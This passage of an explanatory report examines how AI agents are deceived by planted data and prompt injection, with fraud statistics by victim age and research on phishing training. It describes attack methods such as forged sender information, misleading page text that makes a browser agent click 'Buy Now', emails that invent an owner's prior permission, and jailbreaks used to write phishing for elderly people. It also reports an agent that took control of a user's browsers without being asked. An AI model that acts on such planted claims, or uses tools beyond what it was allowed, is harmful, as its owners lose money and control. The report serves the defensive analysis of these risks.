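In ordinary prompt injection, an agent mistakes a stranger's text for an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) showed that an agent can also mistake such text for trusted information. For example, an agent uses the sender's address, which the mail system supplies, to decide how far to trust an email. But the model receives both the address and the message as text, so a stranger can write part of the message to look like information from the mail system. The stranger's email may then seem to include a second one from a friend.

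The agent still follows its owner's instructions, but acts on false information. Even if the woman had taken the sensible precaution of telling her agent to accept bills only from the heating firm's address, this attack could have worked, because the agent would have been wrong about who sent the bill.

The researchers found the weakness in three agents that browse the web: Nanobrowser, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and Google's Antigravity. In their example, the owner asks for a summary of a shop's product reviews. One review misleads the agent about which button is which, so it presses "Buy Now" when trying to open more reviews. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas resisted this attack because it labels the parts of a page with random codes that a reviewer cannot guess. Three programming agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, were vulnerable to related attacks. The agents mistook a stranger's command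 for one from a project's maintainer and ran it, or accepted a harmful change to a program without reading it.

Approval prompts did not help much. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking, but the prompt did not name the button or give a reason for the click. The programming agents gave reasons, but these looked sound because they rested on the same false information that had deceived the agents. A programmer could have caught the problem by checking the change outside the agent, but would then have done the work the agent was supposed to do.

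Across six models, attacks of this kind succeeded between 31.3% and 43.3% of the time in one common data format, and between 33.3% and 100% of the time on data from web pages. Against agents with recent defences, hidden instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while false facts succeeded up to 50% of the time. Those defences separate instructions from data, but the false facts are part of the data.

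Choi and colleagues reviewed nine kinds of defence and judged that four could prevent the attack, all of which developers would have to implement. Restricting what the agent can do and tracking where each piece of data came from both require detailed rules. Random labels work only with some data formats, and stripping out suspicious characters makes the agent much less useful. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports, so their products may have changed since.

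### The argument that prompt injection is permanent

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, offered a general reason the following May. Applied to the heating invoice, their argument has five premises:

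1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on its context, such as who asked for it and on whose authority. Paying a new account is right if the heating firm has changed banks, and wrong if a thief wrote the notice.
2. An agent often knows the context only from what other people claim.
3. It cannot verify every claim before it has to act.
4. An attacker can make a false claim that looks the same as a true one.
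5. If two situations look the same to the agent, it must act with the same probability in both.

So no policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose thieves and honest firms send notices of new bank details that look the same, and the agent, unable to verify them, pays with probability *p*. It then pays a share *p* of the thieves and refuses a share 1 − *p* of the honest firms, so the two error rates add up to 1. An agent that pays 10% of the thieves, for example, refuses 90% of the honest firms.

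The researchers' experiments support the third and fourth premises. They had a model write emails to an assistant whose owner had not authorised it to send anything, and revise them after each failure. The emails got the assistant to send a message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails without this refinement. The most common trick was to invent an earlier message in which the owner gave permission. The best of these emails also worked unchanged against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and against Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. Two of Meta's filters for injected text were little better than chance at distinguishing emails that claimed authority from neutral ones.

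The best reply accepts the logic but disputes that indistinguishable situations will always exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof does not establish this. Whether such situations exist depends on what the agent can verify. A digital signature can prove who sent an email, and a payment record can show which account the heating firm used last time. The agent can also ask its owner, who would know at once that she never wrote the permission quoted in her name.

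Paying a thief is also worse than refusing a genuine change of bank details. If the agent wrongly refuses, the heating firm waits a few days for its money, but if it pays a thief, the woman loses $1,800. She can therefore accept many wrong refusals of new accounts while letting the agent answer routine mail freely. The argument rules out a fully independent agent that never makes either mistake, but not one that can safely pay familiar bills. However, attackers can keep inventing claims that no existing check covers.

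In one of the experiments, owners reduced the risk by telling the agent what needed their approval. A colleague's email contained two requests. The owner had authorised one but not the other, which was to write to an outsider. When the owner had described only what the agent was allowed to do, GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the owner had also said that outside messages needed approval, the figures were 12% and zero. Such an instruction takes little time to write, but the owner has to anticipate the need for it.

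Agents were also harder to mislead after they had seen some legitimate requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond what its owner had delegated when it had no history of earlier requests, and 7.0% when it had seen some legitimate ones. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 improved less. An agent may therefore be easiest to mislead when it is new, which is also when its owner knows least about it.

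### Low rates and many attempts

Agents are now deceived much less often in developers' own tests with hidden instructions. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios in July 2026, and none of the attacks succeeded, The Decoder reported. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic warns that a model may do well against familiar attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones.

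Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan that covers programming, software tools and control of a computer's screen. A single prompt injection attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Most of the successes came when the agent was controlling a screen. The model was tested without the specific protections against prompt injection that Anthropic adds to many of its products.

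Other developers' models did worse on an earlier version of the test. Anthropic reported in July that, within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against its own Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, although British and American government institutes helped to build the test.

A low rate per attempt can still add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

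1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

Suppose one malicious email a week reaches the woman's agent. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is about 5%. At 3.1%, the single-attempt rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, that chance is about 81%.

These figures are probably too high, because real attempts are not independent. The formula predicts a 38% chance that at least one of 15 attempts against Sol would succeed, but the measured figure was 20%. Some attacks fail however often a criminal repeats them, and others work repeatedly. Successes were also clustered in programming tests of Opus 5. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and succeeded in 0.56% of all attempts, and all the successes came from 13 scenarios. With Anthropic's detectors switched on, it succeeded at least once in four scenarios.

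A criminal who emails many people does not need any particular agent to obey. Suppose a campaign of a million emails reaches 100,000 inboxes with agents. If 0.1% of those agents obey, and each sends the thief $1,800, the thief takes $180,000 from 100 victims. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually do not know the exact system they face, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The first protection is weaker for a product that anyone can buy, because a criminal can subscribe to the same agent, test emails on it in private and send only one that works.

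The 100 victims in this example may have been just as careful as the other 99,900 owners. They may have had the same agent and settings and received the same email. If the only difference is how the model happened to respond, it makes no sense to blame the victims.

### Copycat shops and documented losses

The best-known case outside the laboratory involves chatbots. Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer, went into administration in January 2026. The retailer Next bought the brand, and Russell & Bromley's own website closed. Fraudsters set up copies of the site to catch customers who were still looking for it. According to RUSI, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found in June that ChatGPT was including some of the copies in its answers.

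Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley bags. ChatGPT replied with products, prices and links, and some of the links led to fake shops, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026). The fake shops advertised discounts of up to 80%, and their web addresses combined the brand's name with words such as "official" or "london".

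AI recommendations brought hundreds of visitors a day to copycat websites that took payment for goods that never arrived, according to National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*. The British consumer-protection body suggests that criminals planted documents in the models' training data. It cites research showing that such poisoning is possible, but that research does not establish that it happened here. ChatGPT linked to its sources, which suggests that it may simply have found the sites while searching the web.

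A careful shopper had a fair chance of avoiding these shops. National Trading Standards advises people to distrust very low prices, look for odd spellings in the address, find the registered company's details and use a scam checker. An 80% discount is a strong warning. But Ask Silver's co-founder says that such copies are hard to spot by eye, and a shopper who knew the old site had closed might expect a clearance sale at a new address. These precautions also require the shopper to look at the shop, and someone whose agent finds and pays for the bag may see only a receipt.

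Few losses have been documented in detail. A Tom's Guide reporter lost money after following a link that an AI tool had recommended, according to *ChatGPT Returned Links to Convincing Fake Retail Sites*, a short Particle.news digest of other outlets' reporting. This suggests that a professional interest in technology does not protect users enough, although the reporter followed the link personally and no agent made the payment. OpenAI removed the reported pages from ChatGPT's index and added a form for reporting others.

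Even without an attacker, expert owners do not always know what their agents will do. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes asking a programming agent why a stray scrollbar had appeared in software he was writing. When he came back to his computer, the agent was opening windows in his web browsers. He had not told it to use a browser and had been fairly sure that it could not control one that way. No harm resulted, but Willison, a software developer who had used the model for two days, had not foreseen how it would handle an ordinary request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* likewise discusses reports that concerned owners' files, not stolen money.

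None of this gives a reliable estimate of what consumers have lost through personal agents. National Trading Standards counts visits to fake shops, and the laboratory studies count simulated thefts. According to RUSI, reports to Britain's national fraud service that identified AI as an enabler rose by 370% in 2025–26, but these can include frauds in which only the criminal used AI.

The record may be thin because attacks are rare or usually fail, or because few people yet let agents shop for them. John Lewis, a large British department store, told Reuters that AI agents account for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier. Losses may also go unrecognised. If a bank cannot tell an agent's payment from its customer's, it will record the theft as an ordinary mistaken transfer, and the owner may never learn what the agent had read.

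### What an owner could have seen

An owner can foresee failures that follow from permissions she understands. If she lets an agent write to anyone, it may write to the wrong person, and she can greatly reduce that risk with a one-sentence instruction requiring her approval for outside messages. She can also be wary of a shop she visits herself, particularly one that sells expensive shoes at 80% off. It is fair to hold her partly responsible for these losses, provided the permission was explained in plain words during the agent's setup.

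The scam in which someone poses as the owner's mother in hospital is harder to classify. An owner who saw the conversation could ring her mother, or might know that her mother was in the next room. But the agent has the conversation in a channel the owner may not be watching, and it might pay for the parking, the prescriptions and the flight before she looks at her phone. She can stop the scam only if the agent shows her the first request and waits for her answer. Unless she changes the setting, the developer decides whether the agent does this, so an owner who never got the chance to recognise the scam has not been careless.

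A careful user cannot guard against forged facts, like the hidden text in the invoice. She cannot correct her agent's mistake about who sent a bill, or tell from a vague prompt which button the agent is about to press. The developer can give buttons random labels, track where information came from, and test the model against new attacks before customers rely on it.

A careful user would have trouble choosing a safer agent. The figures for Fable 5.1 appear more than eighty pages into a technical document, and they cover hidden instructions, not a stranger posing as her mother. SEA's Chinese results would lead her to prefer GPT-5.4 to Gemini 3.1, but in English the scammers deceived GPT-5.4 more often.

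## Vulnerability: who is targeted, who is deceived, who loses most and who recovers

The woman with the $1,800 heating invoice is 74, and many people would call her vulnerable for that reason alone. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission*, Qasim describes elderly people as "particularly vulnerable" to AI-assisted fraud because they may be less familiar with it and often hold substantial assets they can access online. Unfamiliarity would make a person easier to deceive, and wealth increases the loss from each successful deception. People also differ in how many attacks reach them and how well they can recover, and the ranking of age groups differs across these four factors.

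Most of the evidence comes from complaints to two American agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, collects reports in its Consumer Sentinel database. The FBI collects complaints about online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center. Victims choose whether to report and what to disclose. Only about 46% of the 2025 fraud reports in the FTC's database gave the person's age, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026).

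### Exposure

Younger adults are more exposed to account takeover by one measure. AARP (2025), an American organisation for people aged 50 and over, found that 48% of adults aged 18–49 logged in to other services through a social media account, compared with 20% of those over 50. A criminal who takes over the social media account may be able to enter those services too. Reused passwords carry a similar risk at every age, and 64% of adults did not have a different password for every account.

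Young adults are also doing many things for the first time. *How Teens and Young Adults are Victimized*, an article on the Federal Reserve's FedPayments Improvement website, describes how criminals advertise fake flats and remote jobs to people looking for their first home or job. People aged 18–29 were three times more likely than other adults to report losing money to a rental or housing scam.

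Scammers more often reach the oldest people by phone. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) reports that in 2024 people over 80 lost far more to scams that began with a call than to scams that began any other way. People over 60 as a whole lost the most to scams that began on social media. Older people also reported many calls in which they lost no money, often from criminals posing as Amazon, a bank or Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans.

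The group that is attacked most often may not be the one that loses the most. In sextortion, a criminal threatens to publish intimate images of the victim. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,061 sextortion complaints from people in their 20s and 6,121 from people over 60. But the older group lost about twice as much in total, and roughly $2,430 per complaint compared with $330 for the younger group.

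### Likelihood of being deceived

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers recruited through a seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in northern California. They got the emails by using jailbreaks (prompts that lead a model to ignore its safety training) or by simply asking. Meta's model wrote an invitation to a free coffee at a charity event even though the researchers told it the aim was to scam people for money.

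Each volunteer received between one and three emails, and a web server recorded who opened the links. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked at least once. Of the 268 emails, 12 succeeded: eight of the 91 written by Meta's model, three of Grok's 83, one of Claude's 22 and none of those from DeepSeek or GPT. With a sample of this size, the true click rate among such volunteers could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

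The study had no younger comparison group, so it cannot show that older people are easier to deceive. A fair test of age would involve sending the same messages, under the same conditions, to younger and older people who use email about equally. The study also had no emails written by people, so it cannot show that AI made the messages more convincing.

The figure is uncertain for other reasons too. The researchers acknowledge that the volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual. Members of a computer club may also know more about phishing than most people their age. And the study counted clicks, whereas a real criminal would usually still have to obtain a password or a payment. One of the 12, a retired physician aged 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

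Fraud complaints allow an imperfect comparison between ages. In the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025), people in their 20s reported losing money in 44% of their fraud reports, people in their 70s in 24%, and people over 80 in 21%. The pattern seems to have continued in 2025, when about 123,000 of the 469,597 reports from people over 60 (26%) involved a loss, the same share as the year before. *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often*, Shimpi's chart of FTC data, shows that 41.5% of Illinois reports from people aged 19 and under involved a loss, compared with 16.0% of those from people over 80.

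According to the FTC, older people may be better at spotting fraud, or they may be more inclined to report scams that failed. The kind of fraud also affects how often a report involves a loss. In 2024, 76% of online shopping reports did, compared with 22% of impostor reports. A shopper usually discovers the fraud after paying, whereas someone who hangs up on a fake tax official can still report the call. Younger adults lose money to shopping fraud more often, which raises their share of reports with a loss even if they are no more gullible.

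Other sources show smaller differences or the opposite pattern. In an AARP survey of 1,696 American adults, 41% of people over 50 said they had been victims of fraud, compared with 35% of those aged 18–49. This six-percentage-point gap could exist because people over 50 have had more years in which to become victims. The Better Business Bureau (BBB, 2026), which collects reports through its own scam tracker, found that people aged 25–34 were slightly less likely than consumers in general to report a loss.

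The scammer's story also affects who believes it. After adjusting for population, the FTC found that people over 60 were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to fake technical support in 2024, and nearly three times as likely to report losing it to a prize or lottery scam. They were also 39% more likely to report a loss to a romance scam and 36% more likely to report one to a government impostor. Younger adults were much more likely to report losing money to job and investment scams.

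People who are confident that they can spot a scam don't necessarily check for one. In a survey of Generation Z (birth years 1997 to 2012) cited by FedPayments Improvement, over nine in ten were confident of recognising a bogus request for their personal details, but fewer than three in ten always checked that such requests were genuine.

### Size of the loss

Older people do report larger losses. The FBI's figures for 2025 rise with every age group:

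| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

A small share of very large losses pulls up these averages. More than 12,400 of the oldest group, or about 6%, lost over $100,000 each, according to HousingWire. Losses in the FTC's data are similarly uneven. People over 60 reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, and the 6% of victims who lost at least $100,000 accounted for 70% of it, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). The number of such victims rose from 1,136 in 2020 to 6,769.

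The median loss describes an ordinary victim better than the mean. For people over 60 in 2024, the median was $900 and the mean was about $22,000. *Americans Under 30 Lost Nearly $500M to Scams in 2025* reports that the median for people in their 20s was $417 in 2024 and $305 in 2025, still below the medians of older groups. Younger adults still report losing money more often, and older adults lose more when they do. The BBB's tracker is a partial exception, since its highest medians came from people aged 25–34 as well as those over 65. But those amounts are small, and the median was about $100 or less for consumers in general and for both groups of young adults.

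Multiplying the share of reports with a loss by the median loss gives a rough index of what a fraud report costs at each age. The FTC's 2024 figures give:

| Age | Reports with a loss | Median loss | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 44% | $417 | $183 |
| 70–79 | 24% | $1,000 | $240 |
| 80 and over | 21% | $1,650 | $347 |

The index for people over 80 is almost twice that for people in their 20s, because the older group's larger losses outweigh its lower rate. The index leaves out the very large losses above the median and counts only people who filed a report, so it is not an expected loss.

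Under-reporting could change each part of the index. Of every 100 reports from people in their 70s, 24 involve a loss and 76 do not. Suppose half of the 76 describe scams that a younger person would not have bothered to report. Without those 38 reports, the share with a loss rises to 24 in 62, or 39%, close to the 44% for people in their 20s. Or suppose people in their 70s, out of embarrassment, report only four in ten of their losses, while younger people report all of theirs. Then the true number of losses is 60 for every 76 failed scams, and the two age groups have the same share, 44%.

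The median may also be wrong, because small losses are less likely to be reported. One study compared complaints to the FTC with the customer records of companies the agency had sued. It found that 2.0% of victims had complained where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% where it was higher. About half of the losses reported by people in their 70s are under $1,000. If the study's complaint rates applied to this age group, about 77% of their actual losses would be under $1,000, and so would the true median.

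The same uncertainty affects the totals. The FTC estimates that people over 60 actually lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025. Its estimate for 2024 ranged from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. The low end assumed that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had reported it, and the high end assumed that only 6.7% of them had. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, estimates that online crime cost victims of all ages $148.2 billion in 2025, over seven times what they reported to the FBI.

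Complaint figures also depend on how easy it is to file a complaint. A study the FTC cites found that reports rose substantially after the agency made its reporting website easier to use, and that older adults' share rose more than any other age group's. The earlier website may have kept many older victims out of the figures.

### Account takeover

The FBI received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, or about $76,500 per complaint. The alert published with these figures is about criminals who pose as a bank's support staff. Another 971 people reported SIM swaps, with losses of $17.4 million. In a SIM swap, a criminal moves the victim's phone number to a different device and so receives any login codes sent by text.

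Scammers can take over an account by deceiving its owner, without breaking into anything. The FTC describes a case in which an older adult received an email about a supposed antivirus subscription and rang the number it gave. The people who answered soon took over the victim's account and transferred $50,000 without the victim's authorisation.

Losses from identity theft, in which a criminal uses someone's personal details, are less concentrated among older people than losses from fraud in general. People over 60 reported losing $48.5 million to identity theft in 2025, about 70% more than the year before, according to Fox News. They accounted for 26% of identity theft losses in the FBI's report, compared with 37% of losses from all crimes. The age pattern may be weaker because criminals who already have someone's details do not need to persuade that person of anything.

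For businesses, the nearest equivalent is business email compromise, in which criminals use a hacked or imitated mailbox to redirect payments. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about it, with losses of $3.05 billion, an average of about $123,000 per complaint. These figures combine firms of every size, so we can't tell from them what a two-person business usually loses. A loss that large could easily close a two-person firm, though it might be routine for a large insured company.

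Reported losses can also leave out much of the harm. The FBI says its figures for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays, normally exclude lost business, time, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help. The time a small firm spends recovering from an account takeover may go uncounted too.

### Ability to recover

Money is easiest to recover in the first hours. When a victim quickly reports a fraudulent bank transfer, the FBI's Recovery Asset Team can ask the receiving bank to freeze the funds. The FTC gives three examples from 2024, which are the $50,000 account takeover described above and two scams in which older adults wired $49,500 and $75,000 themselves. All three victims reported the fraud to the agency, and the receiving banks froze the full amounts for possible recovery. The agency chose these cases to show what the process can do, so they are not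 evidence of how often it works.

Many victims don't realize until much later that they have been defrauded. In a typical cryptocurrency investment scam, the victim watches fake profits grow on a screen and discovers the fraud only when trying to withdraw them. The criminals may then demand "taxes" and fees before they disappear with the money. Some victims lose more to recovery scams, in which someone offers to retrieve the stolen money for a fee. More than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 involved cryptocurrency, which banks generally cannot recall.

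Public agencies return relatively little to fraud victims. The FTC sent more than $311 million to consumers of all ages in its 2025 financial year, while people reported losing $12.8 billion to fraud in 2024. These figures do not give a recovery rate, because refunds often concern older cases and banks may separately refund some victims. The Supreme Court has ended the FTC's main method of obtaining refunds in federal court, and the agency is asking Congress to restore it. Help from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which takes complaints about banks, may also shrink. The bureau has proposed halving the staff of its office for older Americans, according to *The Rise of Fraud Scams and Abuse Targeting Vulnerable Americans* (2026), an advocacy factsheet.

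Relatives and carers do some of this work. In 2024, other people filed 15.8% of the fraud reports that the FTC received directly about victims over 80, compared with 2.1% for victims in their 30s. When someone else reported for a victim over 80, the median loss was $6,000, compared with $1,650 across all reports about that age group. Families may step in mainly when the sum is large, or may learn of the fraud only after the losses have grown. An 85-year-old who lives alone may have nobody to notice the fraud or step in.

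Older victims are also less able to rebuild their savings when they don't get their money back. A 28-year-old who loses $5,000 may have little left in the bank but can earn it back over several years, while a 74-year-old who loses $100,000 from a pension fund probably cannot. But a 28-year-old with no savings may miss next month's rent because of a loss that a wealthy pensioner would barely notice.

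### Disability, language, income and isolation

The FTC's annual data book sorts victims by age, state and military service, but not by disability, language, income or isolation. Age may therefore look more important than it is, because researchers can compare it most easily.

Court cases give some idea of the other factors. The FTC and the state of Georgia sued the Stem Cell Institute of America over unproven injections for joint pain and other conditions. Almost all the buyers were elderly or disabled. Their pain gave them a reason to want the treatment, however good they were at recognising fraud in general. In another case, the FTC alleged that Accelerated Debt posed as banks and government agencies and promised to cut people's debts by 75% or more. That offer appeals mainly to people in debt, so a low income or a recent illness can increase exposure to this kind of scam.

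Limited English can increase exposure in a similar way. In 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were impersonating American health insurers and Chinese police to target Chinese speakers in the United States. A person who struggles with English may also find it harder to check with the real insurer whether a call was genuine. Heiding and Lermen write that language models can now translate scams and adapt them to a culture. Speakers of less common languages may therefore lose some of the protection they had when few foreign criminals could write to them convincingly.

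Cognitive impairment can make it harder to question a false story, remember what happened, explain it to a bank or notice a second attempt. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a cognitively impaired man of 76 who died in 2025 after a chatbot that acted as his romantic partner persuaded him to travel alone. Isolated people may also have no relative nearby to interrupt a scam. Either impairment or isolation may matter more than the victim's exact age.

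### Whether old age is itself a vulnerability

If old age were itself a vulnerability, older people would do worse than younger people with similar wealth, health, internet use and family support. The complaint figures cannot show whether this is true because they do not control for these factors. However, older people report losing money less often than younger people, which casts doubt on the broad claim that older people are more vulnerable in general.

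Wealth may account for much of the difference in losses. Baby Boomers, aged roughly 62 to 80, hold about 51% of American household wealth, according to *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026). People over 60 accounted for about 46% of the 2025 losses in FBI complaints that gave an age, so as a group they lost no more than their share of the wealth would predict. But wealth is very unevenly spread among older people, so a typical older victim may not be able to afford the loss.

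Wealth alone does not explain all the evidence, since having more savings does not obviously make someone five times as likely to lose money to fake technical support. Unfamiliarity with computers is a more natural explanation, though it may be specific to today's older generation rather than a result of old age. People who are 40 today may be harder to deceive in this way at 75, but easier to deceive with a technology they first encountered late in life.

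People over 60 are also too varied to judge as one group. They include a working accountant of 61 and a widow of 92 with dementia. In the FTC's figures, people over 80 differ from people in their 60s in how scammers reach them, how much they lose and how often someone else has to report the scam. Age is a reasonable first clue about who may need help, but a rule based on age alone would burden many careful pensioners and miss younger victims, such as a student who has paid a deposit on a fake flat listing.

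### A shield or a second target

A 2025 University of Michigan poll, cited by Fan and colleagues, found that 55% of American adults over 50 had used AI chatbots and voice assistants. Pew Research found that their use of ChatGPT had doubled since 2023. These figures do not measure the use of agents, since someone can ask a speaker for the weather without giving it access to a bank account. Khalil, Ahmad and Ali (2025), in *Redefining Elderly Care with Agentic AI*, expect agents to help older people make appointments, run smart-home devices and use online services. People who find these tasks hardest may benefit most from an agent but also have the most trouble supervising it.

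We can only extrapolate from the fraud figures to agents, because neither the FTC nor the FBI sorts victims by whether they used an agent. The FBI's first count of AI-related complaints, 22,364 in 2025 with losses of $893 million, includes only cases where the victim recognised the AI's role, according to Qasim. The woman with the heating invoice would not be counted, because she never saw the hidden text.

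An agent can protect its owner by removing scam messages before she reads them, but it can also be deceived by text that would not have deceived her. She is safer only if the agent prevents more losses than it causes. Suppose that among 1,000 people who readily believe scam emails, 10 lose money to one each year. If their agents prevent eight of these losses but cause five new ones by obeying planted text, seven people lose money instead of 10. Among 1,000 cautious people, only two might lose money without an agent. Equally good agents would prevent 1.6 of these losses but still cause five, raising the number of victims from two to about five.

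These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies more widely. An agent that is equally good for everyone most helps the owners who were easiest to deceive, and can make a cautious owner worse off. It would also narrow the difference between the two groups, because the same model reads the mail of both. Skill at spotting scams would then protect people less than it does now, except when they choose settings or answer approval prompts.

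An agent can protect its user only from scams it can see. Scammers contacted people most often by text message in 2025 and made the most money through social media, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. In 2024, email was the contact method in a quarter of the FTC's fraud reports that named one, with losses of $502 million. An agent that reads only email would miss most scams, including the phone calls that cost people over 80 the most. If it can also pay bills, it gives criminals a new way to reach its user's savings.

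An agent does little to even out differences in how much owners can lose or how likely they are to recover it. The possible loss still depends on how much money the agent can reach, which will often be more for a retired owner than for a student. Recovery could become harder for everyone if the agent reports a fraudulent payment as a paid bill, because the chance to freeze the transfer may pass before the owner suspects anything. FedPayments Improvement notes that young people may not check their balances regularly, so a student might discover the theft no sooner than a retired owner would.

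### Chatbots' advice to older users

An agent could also protect its owner by recognising that a request is risky for her in particular. Fan and colleagues tested whether chatbots do this. They listed 50 risks in five areas, including finance, privacy and medicine, using 25 reported incidents, 1,000 posts from an online elder-care forum, and six earlier studies. They then gave ten models 500 prompts in which the user was recognisably old and the request could be dangerous. In one, the user asks how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark, which carries a serious risk of a fall for someone with limited mobility.

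An answer was safe only if it acknowledged the risk related to age and also avoided helping with the dangerous action. It was partly unsafe if it failed on one of these points and completely unsafe if it failed on both. The table gives the percentages for five of the ten models:

| Model | Safe | Partly unsafe | Completely unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 56.2 | 30.2 | 13.6 |
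| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 | 39.6 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39.6 | 43.2 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.6 | 49.2 | 28.2 |

Most of the failures were partial. Under these rules, a chatbot that firmly told a 74-year-old to hang up on a fake bank official without mentioning any risk related to her age would count as partly unsafe, though many users would prefer that answer. The researchers also decided for themselves which requests are riskier for older people. For their comparison, they assumed that younger adults handle urgency well and older adults cope poorly under pressure, a generalisation that the FTC's loss rates do not support. The developers have since released newer models.

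The models often failed to act on risks they could identify. When asked directly whether prompts were unsafe for an older person, most models flagged at least 60% of them, and the best flagged up to 95%. Yet some gave unsafe answers to many of the same prompts, and the difference reached 50 percentage points. By extrapolation, an agent might flag a suspicious bill if its owner asked about it, but pay it if she did not ask. The test measured only advice, so it does not show how often that would happen.

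When a separate step examined the risks before the model answered, DeepSeek's share of safe answers rose from 39.6% to 91.8%, and Claude's from 89.8% to 94.6%. Only a developer can add such a step to a commercial agent. One version of the safeguard lets caregivers write their own rules. If her mother's agent had something similar, the daughter could write a rule that made it question any request for secrecy or urgent payment, without logging in as her mother and reading her mail.

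## Protective defaults: security that asks nothing of the user

A rule that the daughter writes once keeps working when nobody is paying attention. Most security measures need more attention than that. Advice works only if people follow it. *Police Urge Passkey Use After Surge in Cybercrime Profits* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that British police urged people to adopt passkeys, login keys stored on a phone or computer, after criminals' revenue from account takeover rose 417% in a year. A warning interrupts someone at a risky moment, as an approval prompt does. A default protects everyone who doesn't change it, and a restriction protects people whether they want it or not. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) describes how Google used both for a second login step, switching it on for more than 150 million people and making it compulsory for more than 2 million YouTube creators.

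### Training and warnings

Companies spend heavily on teaching staff to spot phishing. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on a randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital group. Each employee received one fake phishing email a month for eight months. Clicking the link led to a training page in four of the five groups and to an error message in the fifth.

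Across the ten emails in the trial, the untrained group clicked an average of about 14% of the time and the trained groups about 12%. The gap of 1.7 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the wording of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for an email about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about holiday policy, and training made almost no difference to either. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

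More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to click on later phishing emails. The exercise may have taught them something, or people who finish exercises may be more careful anyway. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, since people who finished a page of plain text did no better afterwards. The hospital's compulsory yearly course had no detectable effect, as employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

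The trial covered a single employer and counted clicks, not stolen passwords. Its strength is that it included an untrained group. Without one, a company whose staff click less each month cannot tell whether they are learning or the later emails are easier to spot. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), an earlier experiment with more than 14,000 employees, found that this kind of training did not make people more resilient and could even make them more susceptible. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) warns that it may also breed overconfidence. Ho and colleagues report that trained employees in that study did no better than people who had only received emails about the consequences of failing another test, so much of the benefit may come from the reminder.

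Warnings vary more in how well they work. In the earlier tests of approval prompts, people stopped between 14% and 76% of bad requests, and some users, like the woman with the heating invoice, never get a warning.

### Automatic protection at login

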